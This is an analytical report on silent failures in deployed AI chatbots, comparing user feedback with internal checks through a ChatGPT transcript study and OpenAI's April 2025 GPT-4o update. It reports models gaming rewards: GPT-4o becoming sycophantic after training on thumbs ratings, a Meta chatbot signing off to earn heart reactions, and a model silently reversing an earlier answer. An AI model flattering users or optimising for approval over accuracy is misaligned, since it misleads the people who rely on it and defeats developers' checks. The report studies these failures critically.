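# Silent failure in deployed AI systems: where users' judgements and internal checks disagree

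## Two verdicts on every answer: the user's and the system's

Companies offer AI systems to the public as chatbots, coding assistants, search tools and help desks. Most of these run on a large language model, a program that composes text in reply to a request and can produce a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. Either the user or the company that built or runs the system may notice the error. The user reads the answer and accepts it, corrects it, complains or leaves. The company tests the system before release and monitors it afterwards. Their verdicts often differ. Users accept answers that would have failed a test and reject answers that passed every test. Engineers and researchers call an unnoticed fault a silent failure, but they disagree about who must have missed it for the term to apply.

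In this report, an internal check is any test or monitor that the developer or operator runs to judge answers, before or after release. A flag is a check's verdict that an answer is faulty or disallowed. A user signal is any user action that bears on an answer's quality, such as giving a low rating, complaining, retrying the same request, or leaving.

### Four combinations

The user's verdict and the system's check can combine in four ways. In the first, the user objects to an answer and the check flags it too. In the second, only the user objects. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude reported worse answers, but the company's evaluations failed to pick up the decline, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. In the third, only the check flags a problem. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the company updated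 GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the users who tried the new version liked it, while some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The fourth case, in which the user doesn't object and the check flags nothing, is the hardest to interpret.

Cloud engineers had drawn up much the same scheme years earlier. In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Their table compares the judgement of an "observer", the part of the system that gathers evidence about its health, with that of an "app", which can be a program, a user or an operator that depends on the system. They call it gray failure when an app finds the system unhealthy but the observer finds nothing wrong. In one type of incident, virtual machines lost their network connection, perhaps because of a faulty driver, but their regular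 "still running" messages kept arriving because they travelled by a local route that avoided the broken part. No repair began until a customer reported the problem.

When only the observer detects a fault, Huang and colleagues consider this the good kind of disagreement, since repair can start before anyone suffers. When neither side notices a problem, they write, "there is no failure at all", though later in the paper they allow that this case may include a minor latent fault.

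That treatment of the quiet cell works better for servers than for chatbot answers. A memory leak tends to get worse until something breaks and people notice, but a wrong date in an answer doesn't get worse. It can remain in someone's essay permanently, and the reader and the company may never find out.

### Was the answer in fact faulty?

The two verdicts therefore don't settle whether the answer was actually good. A complaint or a flag is a false alarm if the answer was good, and an answer that draws neither may still be bad. Somebody could in principle check, but for several reasons the truth about most answers stays unknown.

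One difficulty in establishing whether an answer was right is the amount of work involved. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) began by reading ChatGPT transcripts themselves. Some users asked very hard analytical questions, wanted complex code debugged, or switched between languages. Potts and Sudhof concluded that reviewing a single transcript thoroughly can require extensive research and is often feasible only with an AI's help. They had AI models do most of the labelling, which is reasonable at their scale, but it means that the labels such a study treats as true are themselves the output of a check.

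*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested how well an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, can tell whether a revised answer has dealt with a problem. The judge ruled on revisions of two sets of answers. In one set, an AI model had planted errors, for example by cutting the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of the inactive ones. The other set came from real conversations in which users had objected to something. Human annotators ruled on a sample of the same cases. Agreement between the judge and the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would give), was 0.81 on the planted errors and 0.24 on the real conversations. Real users often point out that something is wrong without explaining what a right answer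 would be, so a judge has little to check a revision against.

Sometimes the standard for judging an answer is unclear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says that it should be vegan. The recipe failed this user, but it was a fair answer to the question as asked. When they used a model to sort real feedback, it classified only 47.9% of the objections as ones that should hold for anyone asking the same question.

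To protect users' privacy, Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations with Claude, especially conversations that nobody has reported. The answers that drew no objection are therefore the hardest for staff to inspect.

### The checks and the signals

Developers combine several kinds of internal check, and each can miss things that another would catch.

- Offline evaluations run a model on a fixed set of prompts, without live users, and score the results. OpenAI uses them for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be.
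- In expert spot checks, experienced staff talk to a new version before launch and judge how it behaves. They can notice a fault for which nobody has written a test, but they see few conversations and may disagree.
- A canary release gives a new version a small share of real traffic for a limited time, and engineers compare it with the rest, the control. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who keep services running, shows why the comparison matters: if the new version fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate rises to only 1%. For its example service the chapter favours error codes and response times, neither of which registers whether an answer is true.
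- AI judges grade answers one at a time or choose the better of two.
- Safety classifiers sort requests or answers into allowed and disallowed, and the operator can block or log what they catch.
- Monitors on live traffic apply rules, classifiers or AI judges to the answers that real users receive.

Wu (2026), in *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes a small monitor of this last kind in unusual detail. It reads the digests and analyses that a personal-assistant system sends out. Five fixed rules check for traces of past incidents, such as an error code in the middle of an article. If a rule fires, an AI judge reads the text, and the program discards any reported problem that the judge cannot support with a word-for-word quotation. In offline tests, the rules caught all six known patterns and none of four new ones. Of 24 past incidents, 16 had left nothing in the text for any such monitor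 to find, for example because a process had stopped silently or someone had forgotten to install a component. The monitor then ran live for 12 days and raised no flags. Wu did not count this as a success, because precision, the share of flags that are correct, is undefined when there are no flags.

User signals are either explicit or implicit. People give explicit feedback on purpose, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choosing between two answers side by side, or filing a report through the "/bug" command in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The company infers implicit feedback from what people say or do next. Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort negative implicit feedback within a conversation into four groups: the user repeats or rephrases the request, points out an error and corrects it, points out an error without correcting it, or asks for clarification. Implicit feedback also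 includes usage patterns outside the conversation, such as whether people come back. All these signals need interpretation, since a user who leaves after one answer may have given up or may have got what they came for.

In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to randomly chosen users and compares their behaviour with everyone else's. Although the company runs the test, the result belongs with the users' verdict because it is based on their behaviour. If users like a flawed update, the result reflects their approval and provides no independent check on the update.

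### Whose silence?

Much of the confusion about silent failure comes from writers who have different listeners in mind.

*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) defines silent failures by what ordinary server monitoring misses. It studies gateways, programs that pass requests on to several companies' models. A web server reports the outcome of each request with a number, which is 200 for success and in the 400s or 500s for errors. A "loud" failure triggers such an error, a crash or an alarm. A "silent" one returns 200 and passes every standard health check, but the content is wrong or the task fails. Pandey and Singh found a silent failure in their own stress tests, which measured how well each conversation kept its thread. With five conversations running at once, the score was nearly perfect. With 100, every request still returned 200, but the score fell to about 28% because the software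 had mixed pieces of other people's conversations into the histories it sent to the model.

The catalogue has only five entries, two of them for silent failures, and its row for faults in the model's own behaviour is empty. Pandey and Singh treat the empty row as a finding about how hard such faults are to document. The row is also empty because they include only faults whose mechanism can be traced step by step through the system, which is rarely possible when a model simply gets a fact wrong.

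Potts and Sudhof classify failures by the user's reaction, without using server codes. They call a failure invisible when something went wrong and the user gave no overt indication of it. A failure is visible if the user corrects the model, shows frustration or restates the request, and mixed if the user catches some faults and misses others. By this measure, 79% of the failures they found in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations were invisible.

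*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives the most general definition. Suppose an operator has deployed measurements M₁ to Mₙ, each with a normal range of values that it takes when the system works. For a system in state s, the detectability predicate δ equals 1 if at least one measurement falls outside its normal range and 0 if none does. A system exhibits evaluation blindness when it is failing while δ = 0. The blindness is incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has installed it, such as a simple pattern search for personal data in answers. It is structural if no function of the available signals could distinguish the failing state from a healthy one. This distinction is less firm than the algebra suggests, because it depends on which signals one chooses to count as available. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in a software library for training models, which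 left all the training curves looking normal. A contributor found the bug by comparing the code with a published specification, which could itself be counted as an available signal.

Bajaj also classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents, or 53%, as silent, meaning that they came to light through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. Potts and Sudhof treat a failure as visible if the user complains, so the same event can be silent in one paper and visible in the other, and the 53% is not comparable with the 79%.

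*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), an earlier study of the same personal-assistant system, calls a failure silent if its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. In one incident, the software saved an error page by mistake, and the language model turned it into a confident report of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The system's owner, reading the output as a user would, caught about 70% of the failures in the study, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. Ordinary users would probably catch fewer, because the owner knew how the system worked and had reason to be suspicious. Wu also points out that the study includes only incidents with a finished investigation, so it misses faults that are still silent.

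A case Bajaj cites shows how far the definitions diverge. Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. If the server returned a 200 (success) status code, the failure was silent in Pandey and Singh's sense. If the passenger thanked the chatbot and left, the transcript contains an invisible failure, regardless of what he did months later. Bajaj stresses that no component checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policy.

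From here on, "silent failure" means a faulty answer that leaves no trace in the signal being watched, whether that signal comes from users or from checks. The term is incomplete without a named signal, because users can miss a fault that a monitor flags, or the reverse.

### Not complaining and accepting

A user who says nothing has not necessarily accepted the answer. They may have checked it and found it correct, believed it without checking, spotted a mistake and fixed it in their own copy, or given up and closed the window. Potts and Sudhof's wording does not clearly separate some of these cases. Their main definition depends on the absence of an overt sign, but their instructions to AI annotators also describe a user who leaves "with a false sense of success". A transcript can show that the user did not react, but not that they failed to notice a mistake.

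Users accept an answer when they think it is good enough given what they know at the time, so even real acceptance may depend on not knowing the answer's faults. If told everything that was wrong, a user might well still accept a draft email with a clumsy phrase, but surely not an answer with the wrong tax deadline. A user may also reject a correct answer that they would accept if they saw the evidence. A company can see from its records that a user stayed silent, but not whether the user would have accepted the answer knowing its faults. The only direct way to find out is to tell the user about the fault and ask again.

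### Ten thousand answers

In an invented example, a help-desk chatbot gives 10,000 answers in a month, of which 1,200 are faulty. Users complain about 120 of the faulty answers and internal checks flag 300, with 30 in both groups. In total, 390 faulty answers receive a complaint or a flag, and the other 810 receive neither. The checks also flag 176 good answers, and users complain about 44 other good answers.

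| | Faulty | Good | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complains and check flags | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Only the user complains | 90 | 44 | 134 |
| Only the check flags | 270 | 176 | 446 |
| Neither objects | 810 | 8,580 | 9,390 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

Each user sees only the answer they received, while the support team's dashboard shows 164 complaints, a rate of 1.6%. If the team investigates them all, it will find that 120, or 73%, were justified. Anyone who counts silence as approval will conclude that more than 98% of answers satisfied the customer. The engineers' dashboard shows 476 flags, a rate of 4.8%, and a manual review would confirm 300 of them and dismiss 176 as false alarms. A company that merges the two lists has 610 answers to look into, only 30 of which appear on both.

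Nobody monitoring the system sees the true fault rate of 12%, which is about seven times the complaint rate and two and a half times the flag rate. Users do not complain about 1,080 of the faulty answers, the checks do not flag 900, and 810 get neither a complaint nor a flag. Statisticians can estimate that last number from the others, but only by making some strong assumptions.

The dashboards can also improve while the answers stay the same. Suppose the company moves its complaint button to a less obvious place and users complain half as often. The support team now sees 82 complaints and a rate of 0.8%, but the chatbot still gives 1,200 faulty answers a month.

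## Failures that users do not mention: a study of 100,000 ChatGPT conversations

A company can start looking for unreported failures by searching its transcripts for annoyed users. Anthropic seems to have tried this. The leaked source code of Claude Code contained a text pattern, full of swear words, for spotting frustration. In a podcast interview, transcribed in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 877 transcript* (2026), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts said he thought the pattern would seldom raise a false alarm but would miss a great deal. His own company's much longer pattern also caught only a fraction of what went wrong, so he and his co-author Moritz Sudhof set out to count the failures that users do not mention.

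### The conversations

*WildChat* (2024), by Wenting Zhao and colleagues, introduced the collection the study used, which holds about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Zhao's team gave people free access to the chatbot in return for permission to collect and publish the transcripts without names. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024, with answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the collection is public, other researchers use it too, for instance to forecast how a new model will behave after release. It is not representative of ChatGPT's users, because people with confidential questions had good reason to go elsewhere.

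Potts and Sudhof studied only English conversations. For the first version of their paper, they drew 261,792 of these and dropped those marked in WildChat's metadata as adversarial, explicit or impossible to classify, which left 196,704. They then excluded another 28,141 in which the model had refused immediately, leaving no real exchange to judge. This keeps refusals from dominating the results, but it also removes any harmless requests that the model wrongly refused. For the later version, they labelled 100,000 conversations by a new method. The figures below come from that version unless the text mentions the first.

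### Tags first, then a verdict

The new method has two stages. First, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each read a conversation and attach tags from a long list. Some tags describe what the AI did, such as making a factual error, showing false confidence or drifting off topic. Others describe what the user did, such as correcting the AI, repeating a request or abandoning the thread. Second, using only the tags, Opus 4.6 decides whether the conversation contains no failure, a visible one, an invisible one or a mixture, and sorts the invisible failures into types.

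The final judge's verdicts were more consistent when it was given only the tags. Agreement on the verdict reached a kappa of 0.84 with the tags alone, compared with 0.62 with the transcript alone and 0.77 with both.

This consistency must reduce validity to some extent. Two judges who receive the same list of tags have little left to disagree about. In the first version of the paper, the second stage was a rule: a failed conversation with a "false confidence" tag and no tag for an overt reaction became a "confidence trap". The hard judgements happen in the first stage, when a model decides whether an answer contains an error, and agreement there is much weaker. Kappa was 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence, and it averaged 0.47 over all the tags that describe the AI. If a tag is wrong, the second-stage judges will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement will still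 be high.

Agreement was 0.84 for judges who had only the tags and 0.77 for judges who could also read the conversation. Perhaps some were correcting bad tags, or perhaps long transcripts confused them. Agreement figures can't be used to tell which, but verdicts from people who had not seen the models' labels could. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations alongside the model's analysis and thought the labels were of high quality. They also remarked that the model caught problems they tended to overlook. That is an advantage of the method, but a reader who sees the label first is also easier to persuade.

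### Four failures in five

By this method, 62,557 of the 100,000 conversations contained a failure. Of these, 79% had only invisible failures, 12% had only visible ones and 9% had both. A company that watched for any overt reaction would have noticed a failure in about 21% of them, and where there were both kinds, it would have missed some of the failures.

The first version, using the same source, put the failure rate at 18%. In that version, Potts and Sudhof counted only conversations in which the user's goal was not met, and they tuned the tagging to leave out doubtful cases. The later method counts a failure anywhere in the conversation. The share of ChatGPT conversations that "failed" more than tripled when the method changed, so neither number should be cited as the model's error rate. The share of failures that were invisible barely changed, from 78% to 79%.

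Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible failures into eight types, which they call archetypes. A conversation can belong to more than one type. The last two columns of the table give the kappa for each type when the judges had only the tags and when they had only the transcript.

| Archetype | What happens | Tags only | Transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user stops writing with the goal unresolved | 0.81 | 0.16 |
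| Silent mismatch | The AI competently answers a different question from the one intended | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty and the user accepts it | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from the user's goal | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Death spiral | The AI repeats itself in spite of corrections | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI reverses an earlier statement without admitting it | 0.54 | 0.49 |
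| Partial recovery | Someone spots the problem, but the repair is incomplete | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Mystery failure | The goal fails and no other type explains why | 0.84 | 0.44 |

Walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps are among the most common failures that users do not mention. In a walkaway, a user might ask why a spreadsheet formula fails, get a general lesson on formulas, and never write again. One of the paper's transcripts comes close to a silent mismatch. A teacher asked for 75 words of directions for whoever would run the first meeting of a school's professional learning group. The model gave a generic list (welcome everyone, do an icebreaker, set guidelines) that ran over the word limit, and it did not ask about the grade or subject.

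In the paper's worked example of a confidence trap, a user asked which American city had the most gun murders in 2019, and the model answered Baltimore. The user asked for the number, which was 348 homicides, then asked about Chicago, which had 492, and finally asked which city had the most homicides. This time the model answered Chicago, without mentioning that it had changed its answer. The first answer was wrong, but the definition also requires the user to accept it without challenge. The question about Chicago looks a lot like checking, and the user may well have left with the right city. A failure can therefore count as invisible under the paper's definition even though the user noticed it.

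### Software and creative writing

Potts and Sudhof compared subjects by measuring how much more often each archetype appeared in a subject than it would if the two were unrelated. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development. Silent mismatches clustered in creative writing and, less strongly, in interface design, while confidence traps and contradictions were associated with factual subjects. The measure can exaggerate small differences, and the contrasts are weaker in plain percentages.

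The result for software makes sense, because programmers can run the code and come back with the error message when it crashes. Users can't test a short story this way. Potts and Sudhof suggest that fields with few visible failures deserve more worry, because only close analysis will find the mistakes there. That is plausible for questions of fact but less so for fiction, where a user who didn't object to a story may have liked it, even if a model classified it as missing what the user wanted.

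### One message and no chance to object

In most WildChat conversations (63.5% of the first version's sample), the user writes only once. Someone who sends a single message can't object to the reply within the transcript, so almost any failure in such a conversation will count as invisible. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

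If every failure in one-message conversations was invisible, those two percentages imply that such conversations supplied about 58% of all failures (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.50 = 0.79). This probably explains why the invisible share was so steady between the two versions of the paper. As long as most of the data comes from people who write once, that share can't fall very far, regardless of how strict the judge's definition of failure is.

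Even the 50% includes some failures that users had no chance to mention, because no transcript contains a reaction to its own last answer. A complaint detector would miss about 79% of failures if people use the service as they used WildChat. The 50% figure is closer to how often users let a failure pass while they are still there to object, though it is probably too high.

### When leaving means satisfaction

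Search companies faced the problem of silent users long before chatbots. Someone who types a query and clicks on nothing may have found no answer, or may have read the answer on the results page. Researchers call the second case good abandonment. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) summarises earlier work on search logs in which much of the abandonment was good, especially on phones. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) cites evidence that a large share of abandoned searches came from users who had planned to read the answer on the results page.

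AI-written answers at the top of the page make searches that end without a click more common and harder to interpret. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft asked trained judges to review search sessions, using video recordings of what the user saw and did. The judges considered 1,008 of the 1,895 queries without a click (53.2%) successful, and 325 of the 5,009 queries with a click failures. Hwang and colleagues deliberately included many difficult sessions, so these are not rates for search in general. The judges also had to infer success from behaviour, because nobody asked the users.

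Hwang and colleagues then trained a model to make the same distinction from scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) was 0.68 on queries without a click, compared with 0.50 for guessing and 0.45 for an older rule. WildChat contains only transcripts and the technical headers of each request, so it does not show whether a user read the whole answer, copied it or closed the window after one line.

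This objection doesn't apply to the whole 79%. Potts and Sudhof count leaving as a failure only if the judge also concludes that the answer fell short, and a date that is confidently wrong is an error even if the reader left content. The walkaway is more vulnerable to the objection because the judge has to guess whether an incomplete answer was enough for this particular person. Potts and Sudhof write in its definition that "the absence of a signal IS the signal". Judges who read only the transcripts agreed about walkaways 49% of the time. The category also grew between versions, from 5.9% of the failures to the most common archetype. The users' behaviour was the same in both, so most of the growth must come from the change in sampling and labelling.

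### A model decides what counts as a failure

An overly strict judge inflates the share of failures that count as invisible, even if it never misclassifies a user's reaction. Suppose that 40 of 100 conversations contain a fault and users react to 12 of them, so that 70% of the failures are invisible. If the judge finds all 40 but also marks 15 good conversations as faulty, those 15 count as invisible too, because their users had nothing to complain about. The study would then report 55 failures, 78% of them invisible. A judge can also lower the share by missing faults so subtle that users missed them too. No one knows which error is larger here, so they can't be assumed to cancel out.

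The results also depend on which model labels the conversations. For the first version, Potts and Sudhof had two other models label a random 2,000 conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 produced much the same mix of archetypes as Claude Sonnet, the original labeller. GPT-5.2 put far more conversations in the "mystery" category, which Potts and Sudhof attribute to it attaching fewer tags. They may be right, but GPT-5.2 was also the only labeller from outside the Claude family.

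Potts and Sudhof also have a commercial interest in the result. Both work at Bigspin AI, which Potts founded. In the interview with TWiT, he described its product as an app that uses specialised models to detect invisible failures, helping product managers see how people's conversations with their AI are going. He said services offering medical advice, scheduling and professional coaching would want it. Bigspin AI's *llms.txt* (2026), a company description written for AI systems to read, advertises "detecting conversation failures that standard monitoring misses". A high share of invisible failures could help sell such a product. This is not evidence of a mistake, and Potts and Sudhof published their code and data, so a sceptic can rerun the labelling with another judge or have people check a sample blind.

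### Old questions, newer models

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were old models by 2026, so Potts and Sudhof tested whether newer models still had the problem. They took 2,000 one-message conversations from WildChat and had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer the same prompts. They call this set Future-2K. The original answers failed in 41.7% of cases, compared with under 10% for the newer models. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

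The fall in failures is the more informative result, and it is hard to reconcile with a prediction in the first version of the paper. For that version, Claude Opus examined 1,044 failed conversations and attributed 91% of them at least partly to how the model and the user interacted, as when the model guesses at a vague request instead of asking. Potts and Sudhof estimated that 94% of such failures would persist even with a more capable model. When they ran more capable models, most of the failures on these prompts disappeared. Guessing without asking remained common, with its tag appearing on 39.5% of the original answers and 21.7% of Sonnet's. The tag for giving more than the user asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%. These two tags are among those on which the labelling models agreed least, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.10 respectively.

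Some of the improvement may only reflect errors that the judging models missed. In the first version, Potts and Sudhof defended their labels partly by arguing that the labelling model was far more capable than the one it judged. That argument doesn't apply to Future-2K, because three of the four models that wrote the new answers also did the tagging, and Opus 4.6 made the final judgement on its own answers. A model that doesn't know a fact is unlikely to notice when it gets that fact wrong.

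The finding that most failures "stayed" invisible is much weaker, because no user saw the new answers. Each transcript ends with the model's answer, so a failure has almost no way of becoming visible. The replay can't show whether people in 2026 notice more mistakes than people did in 2023, or whether better-written answers make them notice fewer. It also can't show drift, repeated errors or recovery over several turns, a limit that Potts and Sudhof acknowledge. People ask more of a system as it improves, so prompts written for GPT-3.5 probably understate how often newer models fail at what users now want.

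### Experienced users and viral prompts

The share of failures that are invisible also depends on the user's skill with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) labelled nearly 27,000 conversations from a larger WildChat collection that runs to mid-2025, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate each user's skill. Among the least skilled users, 24% of conversations contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% contained a failure, but only 22.1% of those failures were invisible. Skilled users attempted harder tasks and pushed back when the answers disappointed them.

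This result is less striking because the two measurements are not independent. The skill rating depends partly on how the user responds to the AI. Passive acceptance was the strongest single mark of low skill, and repeated refinement was typical of high skill. Objecting to a bad answer therefore tends to raise a user's skill rating and also makes the failure visible. Skill still predicted visibility after Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length and task difficulty, but those controls can't remove the overlap between the measurements.

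In 2023 a recipe for making ChatGPT write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, went viral. It accounts for 4,335 of the conversations sampled in the second study, all from before October 2024, or roughly a quarter of the sample for those months. The resulting prompts often did not match what the user had specified. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat collections, had already identified Midjourney prompts as a distinct cluster in WildChat. Potts and Sudhof removed the recipe's conversations from most of the second study's analyses. The original 100,000 conversations come from the same period, so the recipe may well account for a large part of the failures there.

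They also removed 1,654 conversations in which someone had apparently connected the free service to a group chat for the game Blockman Go, but other automated traffic may remain. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the larger collection. It uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity. The 100,000 conversations predate that cut-off, but the second study's sample runs almost a year past it, so some of the users who never objected to a bad answer in those later months may have been programs.

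## When test users approved and expert testers had doubts: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, a test group of ChatGPT users approved of an update that OpenAI began withdrawing four days after the release started. The update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it put flattering and agreeing with people ahead of accuracy or useful criticism. OpenAI writes that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Most of what outsiders know about the episode comes from the company's account of 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), written for The New York Times, adds some details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

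### Ratings as a reward

To make each version of GPT-4o, OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

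The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is an answer's score on one signal, and each w is that signal's weight. OpenAI says the relative weights shape the finished model, but it has not published them or confirmed the formula.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and brought in fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each looked beneficial, but OpenAI said that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

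An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, while the new ratings signal, after weighting, scores the flattering answer 0.12 higher. If engineers test this change alone, the candid answer still leads by 0.08. Another change raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.10, and it also passes when tested alone. With both changes in place, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, so training starts to push the model towards flattery even though the primary signal is unchanged.

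OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal conclusion, that the company had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. It's also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings in training was, because OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described them as a regular part of how it teaches its models.

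Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that GPT-4o could get high scores from it too easily. Lambert also cites OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks whether their business plan is good has a stake in the answer, unlike a stranger grading the same reply.

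Meta has published an experiment of this kind, including the weight given to each signal in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for a third signal, which predicted whether a user would react to an answer with a heart. Each version then answered at least a million real prompts.

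| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model learned to say goodbye because people often give a heart as they end a conversation. In one sample, it answered a greeting by wishing the user a wonderful day and signing off. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. They warn elsewhere that the heart signal, used alone, would mostly reward a positive tone.

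The most heavily optimised version won the live test when judged by hearts alone. OpenAI's review had a similar weakness, because thumbs ratings were both a training reward and one of the measures in its A/B test. If a company trains a model to earn a certain rating, a higher rating means the training worked, but the company can no longer use that rating to tell whether the answers are better.

### The review before launch

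Engineers had built many candidate versions of the update. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company chose the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tested these on some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

Choosing the candidate that users liked most is also a way of optimising for approval. If users enjoyed being flattered, this would have favoured the most flattering candidate even if none had learned from thumbs ratings. Users' approval therefore influenced the update during training, in the choice of candidate and in the decision to launch.

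The results of OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The company also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. It used its tests for false statements and deception mainly to track progress. A model that praised a well-meaning person's bad idea would have got through these checks easily.

No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the review did not yet include their work. A suitable test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The blindness was therefore incidental, in Bajaj's terms.

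That left the expert spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks". Some testers had found the new version slightly off. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be literally true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the testers' doubts were more specific than "slightly off" suggests.

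OpenAI had to choose between positive test results and the judgement of a few expert testers who could not yet support their doubts with measurements. It launched the update because test users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call". Lambert finds the choice understandable, since researchers are used to trusting measurements over gut feeling and had perhaps hundreds of favourable signals. How understandable it was depends on how often the testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI has not disclosed. Ignoring them again was reasonable if they objected to nearly every version, but a serious mistake if they seldom objected.

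### From Thursday to Tuesday

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away and posted examples of absurd praise. One asked, mockingly, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI spent two days watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

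The previous version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding by reverting to an earlier version.

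GG had been in use for about a month without a comparable outcry. In March, Altman and other leaders received a run of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. These emails read as compliments, but they were also an early sign of the fault. People seem to have complained about HH because the flattery had suddenly become ridiculous. Milder flattery had drawn thanks from some users and no similar outcry, so the end of the complaints in late April was poor evidence that the fault had gone.

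### How users came down on both sides

The test group liked the update, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it. The company has not published the size of the test group, the length of the trial or the ratings, so any explanation of the difference is partly guesswork.

The simplest explanation is that an average can rise while a minority becomes very unhappy. In a test group of 100,000 people, the new version might please 3,000 who had been indifferent and repel 1,000 who had been content, and the company would see a net gain of 2,000. If it also repelled 1% of the roughly 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time, 5 million people would be unhappy, and a small fraction of them could fill social media with examples. If this explanation is right, both signals are accurate, and Lambert's suggestion that the new model may have been a better assistant for most purposes could even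 be correct.

The same person may also judge an answer differently over time. A user may sincerely give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises their essay, then doubt the praise after the tenth compliment, or after seeing a stranger's soggy cereal café praised in the same way. Sycophancy is easiest to see by comparing many answers, but each rating covers only one. OpenAI made a similar point in its first statement, saying that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

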